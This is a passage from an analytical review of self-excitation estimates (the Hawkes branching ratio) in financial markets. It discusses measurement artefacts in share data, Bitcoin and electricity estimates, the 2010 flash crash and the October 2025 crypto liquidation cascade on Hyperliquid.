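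The total n differed much less, with medians of 0.72 for raw events and 0.54 for cleaned ones, because double counting has two effects that partly offset each other. It adds false triggering, but it also spreads the real triggering over about twice as many events. Lee's approximation is

n(raw) ≈ s + n(clean) × (number of clean events / number of raw events),

where s is the share of raw events that have another event within a millisecond after them. For Intel in May 2017, s was 0.45, and cleaning reduced 32,710 events to 15,888. With a clean n of 0.44, the formula gives 0.45 + 0.44 × 0.49, or about 0.66, which matches the raw fit to within 0.01.

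The same arithmetic applies to any log that records one action twice. If a platform for AI agents logs every action when an agent requests it and again a millisecond later when it is complete, the formula becomes n(raw) ≈ 0.5 + 0.5 × n(clean). An analyst would find an n of 0.5 on a platform where no agent reacted to another, and 0.95 where the true value was 0.9.

Cleaning removes gaps shorter than a millisecond by definition, so their absence afterwards proves nothing. In a better test, Lee simulated price moves from the cleaned models of four stocks, added artefacts as frequent and as long as the real ones, and fitted the result with and without cleaning. The mass within one second was 1.6 to 6.4 times as large without cleaning as with it, compared with 1.8 to 8.0 times in the real data, and the stocks ranked in the same order. The models fitted without cleaning also predicted about three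 times as much further price movement in the second after an event as occurred, while the cleaned models were accurate to within a few hundredths of a tick.

Cleaning may also discard some real triggering. When Lee added a genuine reaction time of 0.3 milliseconds to the simulations, Lee could not recover it from either set of events while the artefacts were present. The figure of 0.20 therefore covers reactions that take between a millisecond and a second, but trading programs can react faster.

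The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so its market cannot lock and this artefact does not explain its high estimates of n. Maciejewski examined the feed of another future on the same exchange and found near-critical clusters that came from the timing of the transactions. Almost every transaction fitted into one packet, so the feed was not creating clusters by splitting transactions.

### Why Lee reports a fixed window

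Removing the artefacts does not settle the value of n, because the total still depends on how freely the baseline can change. Lee fitted the cleaned Intel events of May 2017 with six different baselines:

| Time between baseline changes | Mass within 1 second | Mass within 10 seconds | Total n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.100 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 10 minutes | 0.102 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 30 minutes | 0.103 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
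| 60 minutes | 0.103 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 110 minutes | 0.103 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| One day | 0.103 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

A busy spell of a few minutes counts as outside activity if the baseline can change fast enough to follow it, and as triggering otherwise. The two information criteria Lee used do not settle which is right, because one selected the half-hour baseline for these data and the other selected a single level per day. The average cluster has 1.2 events if n is 0.18 and 3.8 if it is 0.74. The mass within one second hardly changes with the choice of baseline, because no baseline in the table varies fast enough to reproduce a reaction that takes less than a second.

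Lee's measure is stable, but it shows only how much triggering happens quickly, not how close a market is to criticality. Whether cascades die out depends on the total n, and a mass of 0.103 within one second is compatible with every total in the table. Lee concludes that the total cannot show how close a market is to criticality either.

The mass within one second is still useful for judging how fast a cascade can grow. If only reactions that take less than a second count, the average cluster in the typical stock has 1/(1 − 0.20) = 1.25 events, compared with 2.7 if estimated from the raw data.

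### Bitcoin: 0.75 from twelve days of prices

*Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (Çağlar, Güldoğan and Swishchuk, 2026) estimated an n of 0.75 for changes in Bitcoin's mid-price on the exchange Coinbase, using data from about twelve days in April 2021 with some 35,000 changes a day. The model has one exponential kernel and one constant baseline for the whole period. In the fit, an outside event occurs about every ten seconds, and the influence of each event fades with a time constant of 7.4 seconds. Giving more weight to price changes with larger volume did not change n.

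The estimate is close to an earlier one of about 0.8 for another cryptocurrency exchange, BitMEX, in the spring of 2019. This agreement is weak support because the model's constant baseline could have inflated the Bitcoin estimate. In the data, counts of price changes in one-minute intervals 32 minutes apart had a correlation of 0.30, and a weak correlation persisted for about four days. In the fitted model, such correlations fade with a time constant of about 29 seconds and practically vanish within a few minutes. The longer correlations therefore came from either longer-lasting triggering or changes in outside activity. Çağlar and colleagues gave no standard error, and their time stamps, which are to the nearest second, cannot show faster reactions.

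### Electricity: about as self-exciting under stress as in calm

In the Dutch intraday market, companies buy and sell electricity for a particular hour or quarter-hour, mainly to correct their positions as forecasts of wind, sun and demand change. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* counts each new order as an event and uses a kernel of three exponentials. It covers nearly 2,800 delivery hours in four months of 2024. The median spectral radius was 0.952 in calm periods and 0.956 in stressed ones.

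These values partly reflect the fitting method. To keep the model stable, the software subtracted a penalty from the likelihood whenever the spectral radius exceeded 0.95, and the penalty grew with the square of the excess. Both medians are just above 0.95, so the penalty lowered at least half of the estimates.

The baseline may instead have made the estimates too high. It was held constant within calm periods and within stressed periods, but trading speeds up as delivery approaches, and this kind of fit can wrongly attribute such a rise to triggering. For some contracts, the estimated baseline was the lowest the software allowed, equivalent to one outside order in almost three hours. *Cross-product Modelling* takes this to mean that the share of triggered orders could be even higher than 95%. It could also mean that orders with outside causes were counted as triggered, since new forecasts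 and power-plant failures probably give traders reasons to act more often than the baseline implies.

A companion study by much the same team, *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (Jhabli, AlSkaif and colleagues, 2026), had a looser penalty, which began only when the spectral radius reached 0.99. The study counted both new orders and trades in 2,161 hourly contracts from January to March 2024, and used a single exponential kernel. The mean spectral radius was 0.895 under low stress, 0.922 under normal conditions and 0.893 under high stress. More than 90% of the fits in each state stayed below 0.99, so the penalty had little influence on these averages.

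Neither study supports using n as a warning sign of stress. In the companion study, n did not differ significantly between high and low stress. In *Cross-product Modelling*, the spectral radius was higher under stress in only 53.5% of contracts, and the median difference was 0.0025. But both studies defined stress by an index of trading conditions, such as the gap between bid and ask prices and price volatility, and labelled the top quarter or third of its values as stressed. Almost every trading session therefore included some stress, so the results are limited evidence about crises.

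Other features of the market did change. In *Cross-product Modelling*, the average delay before an order for a quarter-hour triggered one for the full hour fell from 6 seconds to 0.9 seconds. In the companion study, the baseline rate of new sell orders was typically 2.3 times as high under high stress as under low stress. Tracking only n would have missed both changes, but measuring the kernel mass over a few seconds would have detected the faster reactions.

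Lee's results for shares suggest that a fixed window can distinguish unusual days. The mass within one second was about twice its ordinary value on days when a stock reacted to its company's earnings, and about 1.35 times its ordinary value on days when the US central bank announced interest-rate decisions. Part of these increases may come from common shocks, such as the announcements themselves.

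### What makes two estimates comparable

| Market and source | Event | Kernel | Sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, raw (Lee) | Any mid-price change | Four exponentials | Eight stocks, November 2016 to December 2017 | 0.63 within 1 second; total 0.72 |
| US shares, cleaned (Lee) | Mid-price change that lasts at least 1 millisecond | Four exponentials (three for one stock) | Same | 0.20 within 1 second; total 0.54 |
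| Bitcoin (Çağlar and colleagues) | Any mid-price change | One exponential | Coinbase, 12 days in April 2021 | Total 0.75 |
| Dutch electricity (*Cross-product Modelling*) | New order | Three exponentials | Four months of 2024 | Median 0.952 calm, 0.956 stressed |
| Dutch electricity (Jhabli and colleagues) | New order or trade | One exponential | January to March 2024 | Mean 0.895 low, 0.922 normal, 0.893 high stress |

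Two estimates are comparable only if both come with a stated event, time window, baseline and uncertainty, so ranking these markets by the last column would be a mistake.

The electricity studies count orders, many of which never move the price. If a trader splits a large purchase into twenty small orders, a fitted model may treat the earlier orders as triggering the later ones, although nobody else has reacted. The high values for electricity may therefore reflect how traders place orders more than how price changes trigger further price changes.

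The time window can reverse the ranking of Bitcoin and shares. Bitcoin has a higher total than cleaned share prices (0.75 against 0.54), and its fitted kernel also has more mass within ten seconds (0.56 against 0.34). Within one second, the Bitcoin kernel's mass is about 0.1, half that for shares, but the coarse time stamps make that number unreliable.

Differences in how often the baseline could change could account for much of the gap between Bitcoin and shares. The Bitcoin fit used one baseline level for all twelve days. With one level per day, Intel's total was 0.74, almost the same as Bitcoin's, and with a new level every half hour it was 0.44.

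A standard error can be far too small if it assumes that triggering is equally strong every day. For the retailer Target in May 2017, Lee estimated the mass within one second at 0.40, with a standard error of 0.003 on that assumption. Resampling blocks of whole trading days raised the error to 0.052, because the month included an unusual day when the stock reacted to earnings. Even a realistic standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of model. The companion electricity study gives its averages to within about 0.004, but its medians are 0.02 to 0.05 below those that *Cross-product Modelling* found in the same market with different events, a different kernel and a different penalty.

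## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the search for crashes without news

Estimates of n mostly describe ordinary trading, in which nearly all cascades are small. The best-documented large cascade is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. Filimonov and Sornette's estimate of n reached 0.95 that afternoon, up from an earlier average of 0.72. But a single $4.1 billion order from outside set off the fall, and the price fell so far partly because most of the buy orders were gone.

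### The fall, the pause and the recovery

The staffs of the US futures and securities regulators published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its account of the main events. Investors were already worried about Greek debt, and by 14:30 New York time, according to the report, E-mini buy orders had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

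| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 14:32 to 14:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts; arbitrage traders buy futures and sell shares, which carries the fall into the stock market |
| 14:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the exchange pauses trading in the E-mini |
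| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon starts to rise |
| 14:40 to 15:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 14:40 |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

The mutual fund company wanted to hedge shares it owned. Its program checked how many contracts had traded in the previous minute and sold 9% of that number, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order. Over the three preceding days, an average of about 5,900 contracts traded per minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish, but on 6 May it sold about 2,600 a minute.

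Trading volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the pause but added only about 200 to their combined position.

The program's own sales also counted toward the volume it used to set its next sales. Each contract it sold led it to sell another 0.09v contracts in the next minute, where v is the number of times the contract changed hands within the minute, counting the original sale. The gain of this loop reaches 1 only if each contract changes hands about eleven times. Below that, the loop speeds up the selling but cannot sustain it, and the order was limited to 75,000 contracts in any case.

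The pause came from a safeguard against another loop. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop order. The exchange's computer was set to halt E-mini trading if a chain of such orders would move the price more than six index points, or 24 ticks. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

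When the price began to recover, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and investors who were building up short positions that day kept selling heavily at first. The recovery must therefore have come mainly from buyers returning. In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses because they make traders supply orders at the same time instead of racing one another. A single pause is limited evidence for this, as the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause also covered only the futures, and some shares kept falling after it.

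### Who traded, and whether fast traders caused the fall

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the buyer's and seller's account numbers. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May, they classified 195 as intermediaries, which buy and sell all day while keeping their positions small. One condition was that an account's end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the other 179 Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of volume on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May.

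Neither group could absorb an order of this size. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. During the fall, investors accumulating short positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors accumulating long positions bought, which is almost exactly what the program sold. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of the difference.

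To see whether intermediaries behaved differently in the crash, the team compared second-by-second changes in their positions with changes in price. Fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this relationship did not change detectably during the fall. The relationship did change for market makers, who normally buy when the price is falling. On 6 May they sold what they had bought much sooner than usual. In the 2014 version, the half-life of their positions dropped from about 175 seconds to about 90, while the fast traders' half-life stayed near 140.

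Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2014 that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The best evidence for a contribution is that fast traders took a disproportionate share of the last buy orders at a given price. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of contracts sold by accepting the best bid. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before the bid dropped and 15% for the first 100 at the new price. They were similarly quick to sell on 6 May. On an ordinary day, this makes the price change a few milliseconds earlier. But shortly before the trading pause on 6 May, they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell sharply.

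The finding that the fast traders' behaviour did not change does not show whether they caused the fall. A trading rule that is harmless when there are plenty of buy orders can drive a cascade when there are few. The fall also lasted only 808 seconds, so the statistical test could have missed a moderate change. Because positions and prices affect each other, Kirilenko and colleagues drew no causal conclusions from the relationship between them.

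### Did n rise before the fall?

Filimonov and Sornette compared 6 May with 27 April 2010, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Greek and Portuguese government debt. The E-mini fell by a similar amount on both days. Volume rose to 4.7 times the upper end of its usual range on 27 April and to 5.3 times on 6 May. The value of n stayed within its normal range on 27 April but rose to 0.95 at 14:45 on 6 May, which corresponds to an average cluster of 20 events, up from fewer than four.

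On 27 April, n stayed at its usual level, at which Filimonov and Sornette's model attributes more than 70% of price changes to earlier price changes. They classified the day as a purely external event, which is too strong if it means that traders were reacting only to the news. The comparison shows that a large fall and a surge in volume need not raise n.

They also suggested that n could help to forecast flash crashes. At about 14:30 on 6 May, the trading rate was still rising much as it had on 27 April, but n was already above the 95th percentile of the previous day's values. Each estimate covers a ten-minute window, so whether this was a warning depends on whether 14:30 marks the window's end or its middle. If it is the end, n rose before the program started selling. If it is the middle, the window runs until 14:35 and includes the first three minutes of the sale.

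Even if n did rise first, a reading this high is common. An estimate every five minutes gives about 80 per trading day. If two days are alike, about four of the second day's estimates will exceed the first day's 95th percentile, so an alarm set at that level would go off several times on an ordinary day. Filimonov and Sornette examined only two days. Testing n as a warning sign would require counting, over many days, how often it rose without a crash and how often a crash came without a rise.

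The rise to 0.95 during the crash is much harder to dismiss as chance, but it does not measure only selling that triggers more selling. The model counts every change in the mid-price equally, whatever its size or direction. A window centred on 14:45 contains both the fall and the first minutes of the rebound. The model also assumes a constant baseline, which is unrealistic here because outside orders were arriving at a rapidly changing rate. At the peak, 194 price changes shared a single one-second time stamp, so the fit used random times within that second.

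### Crashes that last less than a second

The sell program ran for minutes, long enough for people to notice. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for much faster events. They counted a crash if a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern in the other direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day across all the stocks.

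Shorter events were more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second roughly followed a power law, but this pattern broke down once the sample included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues interpreted the change as the point below which people can no longer intervene and only programs set the price. The version published a year later, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), argued that this is a new kind of market behaviour and not simply a faster version of the old one.

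Their explanation is a model in which programs crowd into the same strategies. Each program tracks the last m price moves, up or down, and uses whichever of its strategies has recently done best. The model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. With m = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 100 programs average about six per strategy, and programs using the same strategy act together. Typical price moves grow in proportion to the number of programs N in a crowded market, but only roughly as √N in an uncrowded one, so quadrupling N would quadruple price moves in the first case and double them in the second.

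These programs act alike without copying one another, because they read the same prices and have few strategies to choose from. This resembles a common shock, but the programs' trades also produce the next price, which they all then read, so their shared reaction feeds back into the market. Johnson and colleagues calculated that adding programs with strategies opposed to the most popular ones could reduce crashes to about a tenth of the size.

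The model reproduces the pattern in the data, but a simpler mechanism could produce many of the same events. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examined all such crashes in the four most volatile months of the period and attributed them to market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges, particularly to aggressive use of intermarket sweep orders.

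US rules generally prevent an exchange from executing an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader who sends a sweep order takes responsibility for trading against those best prices on other exchanges. The exchange that receives the order can execute it immediately, at one price after another, even if better prices remain deeper in another exchange's order book. A large sweep order can therefore push the price through ten levels in a few milliseconds.

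Such an event would meet Johnson and colleagues' definition of a crash even though one trader's decision caused every tick. In a Hawkes model fitted to the price changes, the first change would appear to trigger the rest. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that crashes and spikes were about equally common, which counts against explanations based on rules for falling prices only, but not against sweep orders, which buyers can use too. They acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require data on who made each trade and on which exchange. Without such data, the number of cascades among the 18,520 very fast price moves is unknown.

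### Price jumps with and without news

Another line of research sorts price jumps by whether news came just before them. In *Stock price jumps: news and volume play a minor role* (2008), Joulin, Lefevre, Grunberg and Bouchaud compared jumps in stock prices with news feeds. News could not explain the frequency or size of the jumps, and unusually large trades did not cause them either. They suspected that most jumps happen when buying and selling fluctuate as usual but hardly any orders are waiting in the market.

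In *Exogenous and endogenous price jumps belong to different dynamical classes* (2022), Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen matched news about 300 stocks to five years of order data and found that the two kinds of jump also look different over time. After news, volatility jumped abruptly and then faded. Before a jump without news, volatility grew faster and faster, and afterwards it faded more slowly than it did after news. The difference was clear enough to classify individual jumps by their shape alone.

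This is what we would expect if events trigger one another. A cascade needs several generations of events to become large, so activity builds up before the peak, while a surprise announcement needs no build-up. The method also avoids a weakness of news feeds, which may miss the item traders were reacting to.

However, a gradual build-up can also have an outside cause. On 6 May the mutual fund company's order fed sales into the market for 13 minutes, selling faster as trading volume rose. Judged by its shape, the crash would probably be classified correctly as a jump without news, but also as one that the market generated by itself. The latter is only partly true, because the order was an exceptionally large outside event, even though no newspaper could have reported it beforehand.

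### How vanishing buy orders raise n

In a Hawkes process with a fixed kernel, a price change triggers the same number of further changes on average whether thousands of buy orders are waiting or almost none. In a real market, the same sale moves the price further when there are fewer buy orders to absorb it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that buyers are waiting for D contracts at each price, and that every one-tick fall leads traders to sell S more contracts, because it sets off stop orders or because fast traders reduce their positions. These sales use up the orders at S/D price levels, so each fall triggers S/D further falls on average:

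n = S/D.

In the E-mini, about 500 contracts were typically waiting at the best price in early May 2010, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. If S were 300, n would be 0.6 and the average cluster would have 2.5 events. If half the buy orders then disappeared, n would rise to 1.2 without any seller changing behaviour, and someone studying the sellers' trading rules would find nothing unusual.

Falling prices can make buyers withdraw, because intermediaries can take on only limited risk and volatile prices make it more dangerous to leave an order waiting. If each one-tick fall removes 2% of the remaining buy orders in this example, n starts at 0.6 and passes 1 after 26 falls. Most cascades end long before then. But steady selling from outside can push the price down 26 ticks, and from there a cascade could keep itself going. For the E-mini at the time, 26 ticks was about 0.6% of the price,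 roughly a ninth of the fall on 6 May.

The stability of such a market therefore depends on the size of the disturbance. Small disturbances die out and give a low estimate of n, while a large one can change n as it proceeds. Filimonov and Sornette estimated n separately in short windows, so it could vary between windows, but a window in which n climbed from 0.6 to 1.2 would still give a single estimate. The model could instead let the kernel grow as waiting orders disappear, for example in proportion to 1/D, but this would require a record of the orders as well as the price changes.

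The number of waiting orders may also be a better warning sign than n. Between the morning of 6 May and the pause, waiting buy orders in the E-mini fell by more than 99%, while the estimate of n rose by about a third. More than half of the buy orders were already gone by 14:30, when n had only just left its usual range. One crash is not enough to estimate how often either signal would give a false alarm.

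## The cryptocurrency liquidations of 10 October 2025

The trading records of the 2010 flash crash show who bought and sold, but not which sales led to others. The cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid publishes every trade on its platform and marks the ones it forced, so the crash of 10 October 2025, the largest wave of forced sales in the history of cryptocurrency markets, can be studied more directly. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) calculates n from how far forced sales pushed the price down and how many more sales a falling price forced. At the height of the crash, n was between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes a shock only 1.11 to 1.25 times as large. A record crash can therefore happen far below the threshold if the outside shock is large enough and buyers withdraw. The exact distance from the threshold is less certain, because the estimate covers one exchange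 and averages over the most violent half hour.

### How an exchange closes losing positions

Most of the positions at stake were perpetual futures, contracts that let traders bet on the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. Chitra (2025) explains in *Autodeleveraging* that regular payments between traders keep the contract's price close to the price of the coin itself. If the contract trades above the coin, traders who have bet on a rise (longs) pay those who have bet on a fall (shorts). If it trades below, the shorts pay the longs.

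Traders put up only a fraction of a position's value as collateral. With $1,000 and leverage of ten, a trader can hold a position of $10,000, and some exchanges allow leverage of 125. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange closes the position earlier. In Chitra's example, it does so after a 9% fall, selling at whatever price buyers offer. This forced sale is called a liquidation. If the price has fallen 12% by the time the sale goes through, the account is $200 in debt and someone else has to bear that loss.

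On Hyperliquid a losing position can pass through three stages. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* sets out the first two and Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* the third:

1. Once an account's value falls below the maintenance margin, the exchange sends an order to sell the position on the open market. The margin is 1.25% of the position for coins with the highest permitted leverage. From a position above $100,000, the exchange sells only a fifth at first.
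2. If the account's value drops below two thirds of that margin, a backstop fund called the liquidator vault takes over the position along with its collateral.
3. If the account's value becomes negative, the exchange closes profitable positions on the opposite side against it, starting with those that combine large profits with high leverage. This is auto-deleveraging. The owners keep their gains up to that point but miss any later ones.

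Only the first stage puts a sell order on the order book, where it can push the price down to the next trader's limit. The other two stages move positions between accounts.

### Forty minutes on a Friday

At 20:50 UTC, after US stock markets had closed for the weekend, Donald Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* recounts how cryptocurrency exchanges took the full shock because they trade around the clock and have no market-wide pauses. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* adds up the liquidations on nine exchanges. The times of the auto-deleveraging waves below come from *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026). The times of the price low and the collateral problems come from a statement by the exchange Binance in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering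 user losses* (2025).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Tariff threat; over the next 40 minutes, exchanges liquidate $6.93 billion of positions |
| 21:15 | Peak minute across the nine exchanges, with $3.21 billion of liquidations |
| 21:16:05 to 21:17:06 | Three large waves of auto-deleveraging begin on Hyperliquid |
| 21:19 | Worst minute of forced selling in Garcia Seuma's data from Hyperliquid |
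| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices reach their low |
| 21:27 | Buy orders within 0.5% of Bitcoin's price are down 99.7% since the afternoon |
| After 21:36 | Tokens that traders use as collateral fall far below their normal value on Binance |

Amberdata attributes the start of the cascade to a collapse of such collateral at 20:50, and the only tariff announcement it lists is an earlier one, at 14:57. Binance says the severe problems with collateral came 15 minutes after the low. It has an interest in playing these problems down, because it paid $283 million in compensation for them. But a later tariff threat came in the same minute the cascade began and is enough to explain it. Binance acknowledged in a review, reported by AMBCrypto, that the faulty collateral prices contributed to some later liquidations.

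Estimates of the event's size vary widely. The data site CoinGlass puts it at $19.2 billion, more than $9 billion above the next largest event, according to the news outlet Blockworks. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* gives "over $5B" for the day, but also ranks the event as the largest.

### Calculating n from forced sales

The estimates of n for the E-mini and for shares infer triggering from the timing of price changes. Garcia Seuma instead built n from the mechanism, treating each dollar of forced sales as an event:

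n = k × ρ

Here k is the relative fall in price per dollar of forced sales, and ρ is the dollar amount of sales the exchange has to force per unit of relative fall.

Between 20:50 and 21:20, k was 3.33 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar and ρ was $5.87 billion. Forced sales of $100 million lowered the price by 0.333%, which forced another $19.5 million of sales (0.00333 × $5.87 billion). Each dollar of forced sales therefore triggered another 19.5 cents, so n was 0.195. After all rounds of triggering, sales totaled $124 million, including the original $100 million.

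| Period (UTC) | Price fall per $10 million of forced sales | Sales forced by a 1% fall | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 0.10% | $3.1 million | 0.031 |
| 10 October, 18:00 to 20:50 | 0.10% | $9.8 million | 0.097 |
| 20:50 to 21:20 | 0.03% | $58.7 million | 0.195 |
| 21:20 to 22:10 | 0.21% | $6.8 million | 0.140 |
| 22:10 to 24:00 | 2.4% | $0.1 million | 0.032 |

An n of 0.195 also means that Hyperliquid's forced sales caused about a fifth of the price fall. To obtain ρ, Garcia Seuma divided the forced sales in each period by the price's downward movement. For the first half hour, this is $644 million divided by about 11%. With the estimated k, sales of $644 million lower the price by 2.1%. The remaining nine percentage points came from voluntary selling, liquidations on other exchanges and all other causes.

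The two factors, k and ρ, peaked at different times, which kept n low. In the first half hour, many positions were close to liquidation (high ρ), but each sale moved the price less than at any other time that day (low k). In the next fifty minutes, each sale moved the price six times as much, but most of the vulnerable positions were already gone. If the second period's k had coincided with the first period's ρ, n would have been 1.21.

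An average over half an hour may therefore hide minutes in which both factors were high. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that the product of two averages is not the average of the product, and does not claim to know n at any instant. The low k is also odd, because the price impact that Hyperliquid quoted for its main contracts rose three- to ninefold during the cascade. K may have been low because very large sales move the price less per dollar than small ones, or it may have been underestimated by fitting a straight line to half an hour of violent price swings.

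Garcia Seuma offers two further estimates, but neither removes this doubt. One treats the $644 million from the first half hour as the initial shock. Dividing the $733 million that reached the order book over the whole cascade by this amount gives 1.14, which implies an n of 0.122. The estimate restates the finding that 88% of forced selling came within thirty minutes, since n is the remaining 12%. It assumes that no sale in that half hour triggered another, though nearly all the sales took place then. If outside causes had directly forced only $200 million of sales, the same total would give an n of 0.73.

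The other estimate, from a Hawkes-type model of the number of forced sales per minute, fell from about 0.56 in calm trading to 0.28 in the first half hour. Garcia Seuma considers only the direction informative, because forced sales also cluster for mechanical reasons. But counts per minute cannot reveal chains that finish within a minute. According to Hyperliquid's *Robust price indices*, Hyperliquid recalculates the price that triggers liquidations about every three seconds. The fall in this estimate could therefore mean that triggering weakened or that it became too fast for the method to detect.

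### The backstop and auto-deleveraging as dampers

Garcia Seuma credits the backstop with lowering n at the peak. After 20:50 it absorbed 63% of forced selling, keeping those sales off the order book. In the worst minute, Hyperliquid forced $641 million of sales. The vault took $576 million, and only $64 million reached the book, where it could lower the price.

The estimate of 0.195 counts only sales on the order book. If the other 63% had also gone to the book and moved the price by as much per dollar, n would have been about 0.52, and the cascade would have doubled the shock instead of adding a quarter to it. Garcia Seuma therefore predicts a higher n on exchanges that have no such vault.

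According to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*, the vault earned over $40 million that day. It bought near the low, and prices recovered. If prices had kept falling, the same purchases would have lost money, and a backstop that runs out of money can no longer damp the cascade when traders most need it.

Auto-deleveraging works without such a fund. It too keeps sales off the order book, but at the expense of traders who had bet correctly. By Chitra's count, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way within 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that the exchange took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more of these traders' profits than it needed to cover its shortfall. Campbell and colleagues found that Hyperliquid tended to close accounts completely, with little regard for their leverage. They propose reducing positions partially, starting with the accounts most exposed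 to a further market move. In simulations of what might have followed the first wave, this lowered the expected shortfall by only about 1%, from $538 million to $532 million.

Closing winning positions can also feed a cascade. Short sellers eventually have to buy back, which makes them natural buyers in a falling market, and White points out that closing their positions early took further orders out of the order books. A trader who had hedged Bitcoin holdings with a short on Hyperliquid would have lost that protection and had a reason to sell the Bitcoin. Measuring such effects would require a model in which the price responds to the auto-deleveraging rule. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) replays 16 rounds of that day's auto-deleveraging under several rules. It holds the price path fixed, so it can compare who loses under each rule but not how much each rule damps the cascade.

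### Seven crashes and two failed predictions

If cascades of forced sales drive crashes, n should be informative before a crash as well as during one. Garcia Seuma tested this on seven cryptocurrency crashes, from the collapse of the Luna token in May 2022 to October 2025. Hyperliquid's log of forced trades begins only in May 2025, so to estimate n for earlier crashes, Garcia Seuma inferred the number of vulnerable positions from open interest, the total value of outstanding contracts.

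The model predicts that n rises more before a crash than during similar price declines that don't end in one. In four of the seven cases, n was above the median for comparable declines, which is about what chance would produce. Part of the rise was an artefact, because this estimate of n rises whenever prices have fallen for a few days.

It also predicts that forced sales grow in proportion to 1/(1 − n), so amplification plotted against 1/(1 − n) on logarithmic scales should have a slope of 1. In 157 observations, Garcia Seuma found a slope of −0.24, with an uncertainty range of −0.77 to 0.28. In simulations where the true slope was 1, the test detected a relationship 96% of the time, so a lack of data does not explain the result. Using the price impact that Hyperliquid quoted, instead of an estimate from past trades, gave slopes of 0.02 and 0.38, still below 1.

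One reason is that k and ρ largely offset each other. The correlation between their logarithms was −0.72, so when each sale moved the price a lot, a given fall in price tended to force fewer sales. Forced sales may still trigger others once a crash is under way, but estimates of n made beforehand from public data did not predict when these markets would crash or how badly.

### Early-warning signals

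Another approach looks for signs of instability without estimating n. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should become larger and each value should resemble the previous one more closely. The usual measures are variance and autocorrelation. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, looked for a rise in both before the same seven crashes, using the price and four measures of leverage and order flow on Binance. Such tests depend on how the analyst removes trends and chooses time windows, so Garcia Seuma ran each with 39 combinations of settings. The percentages show how many of them found a significant rise in autocorrelation:

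| Crash | Price | Open interest | Ratio of buying to selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% | 38% | No data |
| November 2022 | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025 | 10% | 59% | 74% |

No column is high for every crash. Garcia Seuma began with October 2025, where the signal seemed to be in leverage and order flow, not in the price. In August 2024, it seemed to be in the price instead. An alarm based only on the record crash of October 2025 would have failed in most of the others. Price variance was no better, because it tends to rise in ordinary markets as well as before crashes.

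The price showed no warning signal before the crashes of February and October 2025, both of which followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that a shock lasting minutes leaves no gradual approach to the crash to detect. This is consistent with a common shock, but the April 2025 crash also followed tariff news and had the strongest price signal of the seven cases. Seven cases are too few to establish that there are two types of crash.

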